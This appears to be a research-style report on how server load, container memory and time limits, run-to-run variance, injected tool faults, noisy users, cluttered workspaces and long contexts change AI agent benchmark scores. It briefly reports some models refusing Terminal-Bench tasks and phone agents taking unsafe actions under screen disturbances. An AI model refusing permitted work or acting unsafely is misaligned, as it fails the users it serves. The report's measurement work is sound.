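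Outsiders can look for such substitutions by comparing many answers to the same prompts. Fu and colleagues cite work that uses this method to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. One changed answer doesn't prove a substitution, because an ordinary batch effect can also cause it. The auditor has to show that answers differ between busy and quiet times by more than batch effects would explain.

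### A test that could settle the question

A tester could check whether load makes answers worse by sending the same questions to the same model on a shared public service and on a dedicated server, which handles no one else's requests. An openly available model would be best, because the tester could install a known copy on the dedicated server. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that response times at the provider Together AI varied less on dedicated servers than on shared ones, although the dedicated servers cost more.

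The tester would send each question to both servers at the same time, every hour for several weeks. On the dedicated server, the tester could record the batch size and the number of requests waiting. Outsiders usually cannot see these figures for a shared service, so the tester would have to estimate its load from response times. This measure is imperfect because a slow network can also delay an answer.

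For every question, the tester should record separately when the answer arrived, whether the wording had changed and whether the answer was correct. The tester should mark late answers for correctness too. Anyone who wants to know how a deadline would affect the results can apply one afterwards.

The tester should also define which hours count as busy before looking at the scores, such as the quarter of hours when the shared service responds most slowly. Suppose the shared service scores 70 percent in quiet hours and 67 percent in busy ones, while the dedicated server scores 70 and 69 percent in the same hours. Something other than the shared service's load, such as a change in the grading, probably lowered both busy-hour scores by one point. Load would then account for about 2 points of the shared service's 3-point drop.

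A dedicated server also helps to rule out changes to the model as the cause of a change in score. In a trial run of GardenBench in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. If the tester controls one copy of a model and a company runs another, the score of the tester's copy should stay steady when the company updates its own.

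To have a good chance of detecting a 2-point effect, the tester would need about 16,500 independent answers from each server in busy hours and as many in quiet ones. Answers from the same busy afternoon are not independent, so the test would have to cover many separate busy periods, and two weeks include only ten weekday afternoons. One run of GardenBench costs about $50 for all its models, so running it every hour for four weeks would cost about $34,000.

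The tester could also overload the dedicated server at randomly chosen hours. If its answers got worse, the cause would have to be in the model's software or hardware, since no company would be managing the traffic. If its answers stayed as good while the shared service's answers got worse at busy times, the tester would have reason to suspect how the company handles traffic, such as by sending requests to a smaller model.

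## Resource and time limits in agent benchmarks

An overloaded server can delay a model's answer, but an agent can also fail to finish because the computer it works on is too small. To fix a bug, an agent may install packages, compile a program and run its tests. Testers usually give each attempt a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and limits. If the agent's programs exceed the memory limit, the system kills them and sometimes the whole container. If the attempt exceeds the time limit, the test software ends it. The tester may then record a failure even if the model was about to solve the task.

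Agents easily hit memory limits because their memory use can jump suddenly. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked a coding agent through 144 runs in containers without limits. The agent's own software took up about 185 megabytes. Running tests or installing packages raised the total to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, in bursts of a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 megabytes but peaked at 4,060. A 2-gigabyte limit would have stopped that run at its peak, although the agent needed far less the rest of the time.

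A slower computer uses up more of the time limit even if the model answers just as fast, because starting the container and running tools took 55 to 60 percent of the total time. Times also varied between attempts at the same problem. Three attempts at one problem took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, so a five-minute limit would have cut off only the first.

### Anthropic's experiment with six settings

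*Terminal-Bench* (2026) presents version 2.0 of a benchmark in which agents carry out 89 difficult tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. When Anthropic ran the benchmark, its scores did not match the public leaderboard, and up to 6 percent of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

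The difference came from how Anthropic enforced the recommendations. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate threshold at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a momentary spike above that amount killed the container. The service behind the leaderboard let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

The engineers then ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

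| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the limit removed nearly two-thirds of the infrastructure errors, mainly by absorbing short spikes in memory use, but had no clear effect on the score. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution when it ran out of memory.

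Removing the cap altogether reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. Avoided crashes could explain at most 1.6 points of that rise, so the rest must have come from attempts that would otherwise have run to the end and failed. With plenty of memory, agents could install large packages and run test suites that the cap had ruled out.

In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models first install a standard set of data-science packages. If the memory limit is tight, the container exceeds it during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which needs much less memory. The limit therefore affects which approach succeeds.

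Anthropic found the same pattern in its other models, though the size of the effect varied. It also tested a second benchmark, SWE-bench, using 227 software problems with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but five times as much memory added only 1.54 points. A smaller effect is expected because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources.

Anthropic had not rigorously tested other companies' models, but Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times with its memory and time limits and five times without them. All 13 models scored higher without the limits, by 0.7 to 11.9 points and an average of 5.6. The researchers lifted both limits together, so they could not separate the effect of memory from that of time.

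### When the time runs out

Time limits can have an even larger effect than memory limits. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on a later version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, ran out of time. The researchers then gave agents up to 32 times as long. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic one. The extra time closed most of that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it reduced the gap from 30 points to 5.

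Epoch AI considers the machine and container less important than the harness, and says they typically have little effect on results unless something is broken. The experiment by Buchanan and colleagues makes the harness's effect harder to separate from that of the machine and container, because much of one harness's apparent advantage came from working faster. That speed would have mattered far less under a looser time limit.

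At the longest time limit, only the smallest models still timed out often, but some tasks remained unsolved. Those failures are better evidence of what the agents could not do than failures under shorter limits.

Delays that the agent did not cause also count toward its time limit. Gupta and colleagues noticed that slow responses from a model's servers, and the resulting retries, left less time to solve the problem. Tasks running on the same machine shared its network connection, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs. A tester who runs more tasks at once to finish sooner may therefore lower the agent's score.

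### How benchmark makers changed the limits

At first, the Terminal-Bench team concentrated on giving everyone the same limits. In September 2025 it withdrew the score of an agent from OpenBlock Labs that seemed to have taken first place. Most tasks had a five-minute limit, but OpenBlock had given every task 30 minutes. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares this to giving one student extra time in an exam. OpenBlock quickly resubmitted with the correct limits and came first again, which showed that the extra time had not decided the ranking.

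Equal limits can still be badly chosen. The task writers for version 2.0 based the limits on their own resource use, and some were too tight even for a correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues helped repair 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, and eight of those 28 had resource or environment problems. Where resources were the problem, they aimed for limits of at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grading program needed. This ensures that the task is possible, but an agent that takes a different approach may need more.

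Most of the gains in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out. The five tasks they name were all among the 28 that later needed repair, so some of the improvement may reflect faulty tasks rather than agents that handle scarcity badly.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 appeared in August 2026 with 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. The Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors occur because a model refuses a task or exceeds the permitted output length.

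Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time. A limit that makes no difference to most models can still lower the score of one that works slowly, so the team will need to recheck its limits as models change. The team now treats any change to an agent's resources as a reason to rerun the benchmark and give it a new main version number.

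### Runs and problems that testers leave out

Testers also have to decide what to do with attempts that crash. Gupta and colleagues counted every failure against the agent, whatever the cause. Buchanan and colleagues removed infrastructure failures, about 27 percent of all attempts, before working out what caused the other failures. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, excludes runs that an outside service interrupted but scores runs in which the agent itself used too much memory.

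Network faults may stop attempts at random, but memory crashes tend to happen on the tasks that need the most memory, so leaving out the crashed attempts can by itself raise the score.

Test runs can also leave out whole problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that this was fairly common with the benchmark of that name, which has 500 problems. OpenAI tested o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 on 477 of them. Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, though it later fixed the faults behind the omissions and ran all 500. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need internet access.

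Epoch AI checked how much omitting 16 problems affected scores. On a public leaderboard, GPT-5 mini scored 59.9 percent on all 500 problems and would have scored 59.8 percent without those 16. Omitting them could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and the true effect is probably far smaller because agents had already solved 11 of the 16 at least once. This is good evidence that Epoch AI's omissions did little harm, but weaker evidence about the 23 problems OpenAI omitted, which may be different ones.

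SWE-bench Verified is now less useful for comparing new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models' training data may have included its problems or solutions, and recommends a different one.

### Generous limits, tight limits and two scores

Generous limits are useful for testing which model is better at programming, because failures are then more likely to come from the model than from a brief memory spike. They also make scores from different laboratories easier to compare, since two systems can enforce the same nominal limit differently, as Anthropic discovered.

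A company that runs thousands of agents has to pay for their memory. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a machine with 128 gigabytes can hold only 32 to 64 agents if each reserves enough memory for its peak use, which may be 2 to 4 gigabytes. Most of that memory would go unused most of the time. This gives the company a financial reason to provide less memory per agent than a generous benchmark does, and its customers may see failures that never appeared in the test.

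Generous limits can also hide waste. Terminal-Bench Challenges is a set of very large projects with no time or resource limits. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes agents that ran a full test suite, which could take more than 20 minutes, when a few targeted tests would have been enough. If the score depends only on the finished program, an agent that wastes hours this way can score as well as one that doesn't.

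A tester can serve both purposes by running the same model, harness and tasks twice, once with generous limits and once with tight ones, and reporting both scores. The results from Gupta and colleagues show how this works:

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
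| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Gemini 3 Flash under the resource and time limits, but 8 points higher without them. A customer with powerful machines and no deadline might therefore prefer GPT-5.2, while one with weaker machines and a tight deadline would have to choose on other grounds, such as price. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 is uncertain under both conditions.

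A small gain does not always mean a model copes well with scarcity. Sonnet 4.0 gained almost nothing because it failed most tasks with or without limits. The gain is useful only alongside the scores, and more useful if the tester separates timeouts, memory failures and wrong answers.

The tight setting should match a real situation, such as the machine a company plans to use, because an arbitrary limit set by a task's author doesn't represent any particular use. The tester should also tell the agent about the limits, as Terminal-Bench 3.0 did with the time allowed for each task. An agent that doesn't know it is short of memory has no reason to choose a method that uses less, so a hidden limit mostly tests which methods the agent uses by default.

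### How many runs a small gap needs

Scores vary even when the machine, model and limits stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts. Within a single combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

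A one-word difference in an agent's output can determine whether it solves the problem. In two attempts at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. After "Let me search", it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. After "Let me check", it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

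To find out how many runs a comparison needs, Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula:

runs per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ true gap)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference between two equal agents at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The standard deviation from run to run was typically 1.5 points, with a range from 0.7 to 1.8. The formula then gives these numbers:

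| True gap | Steadiest agent | Typical agent | Most variable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 3 points | 1 run | 4 runs | 6 runs |

One run covers all 500 problems, so comparing two typical agents with a 2-point gap takes 9,000 attempts. If a tester runs each agent only once, the scores of two equally good agents will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six.

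Smaller benchmarks need more runs. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) calculates the smallest statistically significant gap between two agents that each try a set of tasks once. Only tasks that one agent passes and the other fails help to separate them. If one agent wins all of those tasks, there must be at least six, because one of two equal agents would win all five out of five about 6 percent of the time. Six tasks are 1.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified but 6.7 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 9.1 percent of Terminal-Bench 4.0. In practice each agent usually wins some, so the gap has to be larger than six tasks.

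*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reaches similar numbers for methods that automatically improve agents. The median gap reported in nine papers on such methods was 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, researchers would need 23 independent runs of each method to detect a gap that size reliably, and 181 to detect one of 1.2 points.

Anthropic's 1.54-point gain on SWE-bench is also uncertain. If the scores varied as much as those of a typical agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the gain would have a standard error of about 1 point, so chance could produce it. However, scores rose steadily with each increase in memory, which makes a real effect more likely. The 6-point gain on Terminal-Bench was statistically significant.

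Extra runs cannot correct for unequal limits, such as when one agent gets three times the recommended memory and another has no cap. Anthropic therefore advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

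## Experiments with failing tools and disordered environments

An agent with plenty of memory and time can still fail because a tool breaks or its workspace is disordered. Most benchmarks don't test for this, since their tools always return correct results promptly. Some researchers therefore use fault injection, deliberately causing errors to see how a system responds. Engineers also inject faults into live services, but the experiments below ran in simulated or isolated environments.

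### How to break a tool on purpose

The injector is a small program that sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, the injector passes the call on, returns an error instead, or alters the answer. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), the injector chooses at random for each call. At the medium setting, 17.5 percent of calls go wrong. A quarter of these faults are timeouts, and another quarter are rate-limit errors, which tell the agent it has sent too many requests. The rest are partial answers, out-of-date data and answers in a changed format.

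Such rates add up over a task. If each task needs five calls, 62 percent of tasks will have at least one fault. Suppose every fault is an error that may clear on a second try. An agent that gives up at the first error would fail all of those tasks. An agent that retries each failed call once would fail 14 percent of tasks, and one that retries twice would fail less than 3 percent. A test like this largely measures whether the agent retries.

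Gupta scores agents by pass^k, the chance that all k repeated runs of a task succeed. The measure comes from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass^k = pᵏ, so an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of runs has a pass^8 of 43 percent.

Pass^k can also separate agents with the same average. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. One always solves the same half of the tasks, so its pass^8 is 50 percent. The other has an even chance on every task, and its pass^8 is 0.4 percent. A customer can plan around the first agent but not the second. (The similar-looking pass@k is far more lenient, because it counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds.)

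### Reworded instructions and injected faults

ReliabilityBench is a small study. It has 20 tasks, such as booking flights and handling support tickets, and two runs at each setting, so it measures only pass^2. Its two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, were already old when it appeared. Each model ran in both the ReAct harness, which alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and the Reflexion harness, which also makes the model reflect on its failures.

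When Gupta reworded the instructions and added irrelevant details and corrections, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9 to 88.1 percent. Those percentages match 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs. Each task had eight runs, so two tasks that nearly always failed after these changes could explain the whole drop.

The effect of injected faults is less certain. In one analysis, medium faults lowered the success rate of ReAct by 7.5 percentage points and that of Reflexion by 10. In another, agents facing a mixture of medium faults succeeded in 96.25 percent of runs, so the faults could have lowered the success rate by at most 3.75 points. The two results cannot both describe the same tasks worded the same way.

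Gupta also tested some faults one at a time. Agents succeeded in 98.75 percent of runs with timeouts and 93.75 percent with rate-limit errors, a difference of only four runs in 80. The transcripts are more useful than the percentages here because they show that some agents abandoned the task after a rate-limit error instead of waiting and retrying, which an engineer can fix.

### When disorder changes the ranking

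In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on existing benchmarks with two kinds of noise added. User noise made the instructions vague, contradictory or rambling. Tool noise made calls fail or return incomplete, false or irrelevant information. Models lost an average of 20.8 percent of their accuracy, and tool noise did more damage than user noise. The researchers suggest that a model can often guess what a confused user means, but not what a broken tool would have returned.

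On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Qwen3-Max with reasoning on scored 87 percent in clean conditions, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 81 percent. Under tool noise, Qwen3-Max fell to 56 percent and GPT-5.2 to 61. Under user noise, Qwen3-Max still led, 78 percent to 72. The better choice therefore depends on whether a company expects trouble from its users or its tools.

A language model wrote the noise that caused the 20.8 percent loss, following a prompt that the researchers had tuned to lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while leaving the tasks solvable. A less damaging prompt would have produced a smaller loss, so the figure doesn't predict the loss in ordinary use. The tuning doesn't seem to have put o3 at a special disadvantage, since o3 lost less than most models under tool noise.

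Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, studied cluttered workspaces. They rebuilt 200 tasks from real sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform, and gave them to five harnesses, all running Claude Opus 4.8. They then added old versions, duplicates, corrupted files and files with conflicting values. At the highest level, they made distracting variants of every file in the workspace, up to ten files per task. The scores combine a checklist with marks from an AI judge:

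| Harness | Original workspace | Heavy clutter | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.5 | 83.8 | 1.67 |
| Hermes | 81.8 | 61.7 | 20.08 |
| Claude Code | 81.4 | 62.9 | 18.53 |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 69.4 | 10.45 |
| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 48.7 | 9.49 |

OpenCode moved from fourth place to second. Every harness used the same model, so the model alone cannot explain why some lost so much more than others. DuMate lost the least, but the tasks came from its own users and may favor it. The experiment also does not show whether the losses would be similar with another model.

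Agents that operate screens provide the clearest case of scores from undisturbed tests failing to predict performance under stress. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents tasks on websites or phones, both on clean screens and with disturbances such as pop-ups, slow loading and misleading labels. They ran each task three times in each condition and counted it as solved if at least one run succeeded.

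Two phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, each solved 40.0 percent of the tasks on clean screens. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E solved 25.7 percent and AppAgent 8.6 percent. Someone comparing only the clean scores would have had no reason to prefer either agent.

The two agents went from solving 14 tasks each to solving nine and three, out of only 35 phone tasks. A six-task gap is barely statistically significant, and only if Mobile-Agent-E solved every task on which the two differed. The result illustrates how equal scores can hide a difference, but it is weak evidence about these two products.

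The clean tests also hid unsafe behaviour. An AI judge found no unsafe actions by either phone agent on clean screens, but with disturbances it rated only 80 percent of Mobile-Agent-E's runs and 54.3 percent of AppAgent's as safe. Clean scores were still somewhat useful, because the best of the five web agents came first in both conditions. It solved 85.6 percent of tasks on clean screens and 71.4 percent with disturbances.

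### Whether newer models are sturdier

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They divide reliability into four parts, with twelve measures in all:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness is whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users phrase a request differently.
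- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

The robustness measures are ratios. If an agent solves 80 percent of tasks normally and 72 percent with faults, its fault robustness is 72/80, or 0.9. An agent that falls from 40 to 36 percent gets the same score, so the measure separates robustness from skill. The researchers cap the ratio at 1.

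The researchers use a different formula for consistency of outcomes. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent solves in all five runs, or in none, scores 1, while one it solves in three of five scores 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the researchers also report accuracy.

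They used 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a set of questions that require an agent to browse the web and work with files. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better at judging their overall chance of success and broke fewer rules. Their outcomes were still inconsistent, and some still did noticeably worse when the wording changed, although the latest had generally improved a little.

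Most models, old and new, scored close to 1 for fault robustness. Agents may have learned to cope with broken tools, but the test was also much milder than its 20 percent fault rate suggests. In the pseudocode, the injector makes up to three attempts to recover before it reports an error. These succeed with probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent, so all three fail 10.5 percent of the time, and the agent sees a failure in about 2.1 percent of calls.

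At that rate, about 10 percent of five-call tasks would include a visible failure. Even an agent that failed all of those tasks would score about 0.90 on fault robustness. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of whether newer models handle faults better than older ones.

### Where the fault rates come from

The researchers chose the failure rates of 17.5 and 20 percent to put agents under noticeable stress, rather than basing them on measurements of how often real tools fail. They also chose the mixture of faults, which can matter as much as the rate because a retry may fix a brief timeout but not a permanent failure.

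*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its mixture of faults on public records. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 software projects that provide such tools, and nearly 15,000 of the discussions described failures. In the mixture, 91.3 percent of faults were permanent, 8.0 percent came and went, and 0.75 percent were brief. About 71 percent produced an explicit error, while 19 percent returned something wrong without any error.

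They then ran 25 tasks with three harnesses and two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Under faults, an AI judge's average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The loss was much larger than in ReliabilityBench, probably partly because retrying rarely helps against permanent faults, though the tasks, models and scoring also differed. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. It finished 91.1 percent of its runs under faults, while the smaller model finished 95.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

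Even this mixture is not a representative sample of the faults agents meet in use, because people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that quickly disappears. The researchers therefore treat the mixture as a stress test. Their data show which faults are commonly reported, but not what share of all tool calls fail.

### Faults that arrive together

Both ReliabilityBench and the study by Rabanser and colleagues draw a new random number for each call, so a fault in one call doesn't change the chance of a fault in the next. Real faults often have a common cause. If a search service goes down, every call to it from every agent fails until the service recovers.

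Suppose a search tool is unavailable 2 percent of the time, and each task needs ten searches over a few minutes. The 2 percent could be scattered at random over all calls, or it could be a single outage of 29 minutes a day. The share of tasks that fail is very different in the two cases:

| Agent | Scattered faults | One daily outage |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first error | 18% | slightly over 2% |
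| Tries each call up to four times within seconds | 0.00016% | about 2% |

Scattered faults make the agent without retries look far more fragile than it is and the agent with retries look almost perfect. During the outage, retrying for a few seconds hardly helps. The agent would need to wait half an hour, use a different search service, or tell the user it could not finish. A test with scattered faults rarely requires any of these.

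The outage also affects many agents at once. A company with 1,000 agents might have enough staff to rescue a few stuck tasks an hour, but not 1,000 at the same time. Retries from all those agents could set off a metastable failure, the self-sustaining overload described earlier. A benchmark that runs one agent at a time against a simulated tool cannot reproduce either problem.

In some experiments, a single fault can affect several calls. The permanent faults used by Iannillo and colleagues affect every later call they apply to, so they link failures across one agent's calls but not across agents. In DuMateBench, a program decides every 45 seconds whether to cut or slow the agent's network connection. Each disturbance lasts six to ten seconds and can affect every network request made in that window. But Niu and colleagues did not compare these runs with runs on a steady network, so it is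 unknown how much the disturbances hurt performance. An agent that waits ten seconds would also get past most of them.

### Errors that arrive after the work is done

A tool can time out after it has already acted. For example, a booking service may reserve a seat and then lose its connection before it can confirm, so an agent that retries could book a second seat. The fault injectors in ReliabilityBench and in the study by Rabanser and colleagues return a timeout without running the tool, so retrying is always safe in their tests.

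In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed the software that carries out an agent's actions, or sent it the same request twice. The test system kept a separate record of what had really happened to alerts, support tickets and case files. In 200 such trials, each of three simpler versions of the software repeated actions 117 times, while a version with full safeguards never did. The protected version gave every action a permanent identifier, so the receiving system could recognise a repeat and ignore it. When replies went missing or came late, the simpler software repeated 66 actions in 100 trials, and the protected version again repeated none.

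One version blocked duplicate actions but did not check the receiving system after a crash. In all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had taken place, so its recovery was incomplete. The full safeguards reduced throughput to about one-seventh that of the least protected version.

Xu replayed recorded model responses, so the experiment tests the software around a model and not the model's decisions. It still shows that ordinary scoring can miss errors, because a benchmark that checks only whether a customer has a seat will count a double booking as a success.

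### From fault tests to forecasts

Invented faults are good enough for comparing two designs, as long as both face the same ones. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) gave several harnesses the same 100 tasks and the same schedule of faults. With one recovery attempt allowed, a harness that chose its response according to the type of failure succeeded 94.0 percent of the time, compared with 88.2 percent for one that planned the task again from scratch and 85.3 percent for one that only retried. This is fair evidence that matching the response to the failure helps, but the size of the advantage depends on the mix of faults. If every fault were a brief timeout, retrying alone might work just as well.

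Developers can also train a model to handle injected faults. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two open Qwen3 models with deliberately unreliable users and tools. On the airline tasks in AgentNoiseBench, the larger model scored 46 percent, compared with 39 percent after similar training without noise. Scores on clean benchmarks also rose. But the training noise included many of the same types as the benchmark, such as failed calls and incomplete answers, so a high score may overstate how well a model would handle unfamiliar faults.

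To turn any of these results into an overall failure rate, a company would have to weight them by the share of its tasks that involve a broken tool. The company can get that share from its own records, but not from a fault test.

Gupta advises readers to expect an agent that scores 90 percent on a benchmark to achieve 70 to 80 percent in use. ReliabilityBench cannot support this general rule, because its fault rates do not come from any real service. Rabanser and colleagues do not estimate the probability that an agent will fail in use, because agents can meet almost any website, tool or instruction, and nobody has yet established how often they encounter each kind.

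## Experiments with long sessions, crowded contexts and deadlines

Even when every tool works, a task can put an agent under stress by giving it too much to read, too many rules to follow or too little time. Most tests avoid this because short questions with complete instructions and no deadline are quick to write and easy to grade. To find out what such tests miss, researchers have added length, instructions or pressure to ordinary tasks while trying to keep everything else the same.

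### More to read

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests agents on 15 tasks in simulated email, calendar, spreadsheet and database services. In one, the agent had to find final-exam details in course pages and emails and list them in a spreadsheet. The researchers kept the wording of each task the same but added courses, announcements and emails until the material to read grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model made 75 attempts at each length.

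| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Claude led GPT-5.2 by 24 points on the shortest version, but GPT-5.2 led by about 7 points on the longest. With 75 attempts each, chance could produce the second gap.

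Claude and DeepSeek had context limits of 200,000 and 130,000 tokens, and the harness dropped the oldest text when a session exceeded them. The dropped text can't fully explain the lower scores, because Gemini accepts over a million tokens and its score still fell from 64 to 17 percent. The agents also explored too little. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most of them stopped increasing their number of tool calls, even though the amount to read kept growing.

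Adding courses also adds work, and with it more chances for error. An agent that handles each course correctly 99 percent of the time will get all 100 courses right only 37 percent of the time.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) separates the effect of extra length from that of extra work, which *LOCA-bench* does not. Five models did mathematics, question-answering and coding tasks with inputs of different lengths. Performance fell by 13.9 to 85 percent as the input grew, even when the models could perfectly retrieve the relevant information. Having a model repeat that information before solving the problem reduced the loss. On *LOCA-bench*, Zeng and colleagues also raised success rates substantially by changing how the harness managed the context, for example by clearing out old tool results.

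### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often leave details out of their first message and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by splitting 600 test instructions into pieces. A separate model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In a word problem about making snowballs, the user first asked only how long it would take, then gave the number of snowballs and the rate in later turns. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each conversation ten times.

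Scores were on average 39 percent lower when the models got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved 97 percent of the coding tasks from complete instructions and 68 percent from pieces. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. The models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied too heavily on their first answer.

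Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16 percent, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points.

In a manual check of several hundred conversations, the simulated user's mistakes hurt the model in fewer than 2 percent. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse, because their simulated user eventually supplied everything the model needed. But a real user may notice a wrong answer and correct it.

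Later studies still find a loss, but its size varies a great deal:

- All five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) did worse when instructions came in pieces. The ranking of models on complete instructions did not match their ranking by how much they lost.
- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same problem in systems that look up documents, though at least one model kept nearly all of its performance.
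- *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models still use evidence from earlier in a conversation. By its measure, GPT-5 lost 3.4 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 11.8 percent, and the open models lost 43 percent or more.
- Training recovered 75 to 100 percent of the gap in *Found in Conversation* (2026).

The 39 percent average from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to any particular current model. Someone choosing a model for long conversations would have to test the candidates in long conversations.

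### Errors that build up

A long job can go wrong even if every step is short. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 models to edit documents from 52 professions and then undo each edit. In one case, the model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them again in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference between the two versions was damage. Each edit took place in a new session, so a lengthening conversation could not have been the cause.

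After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost about a quarter of the content on average. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

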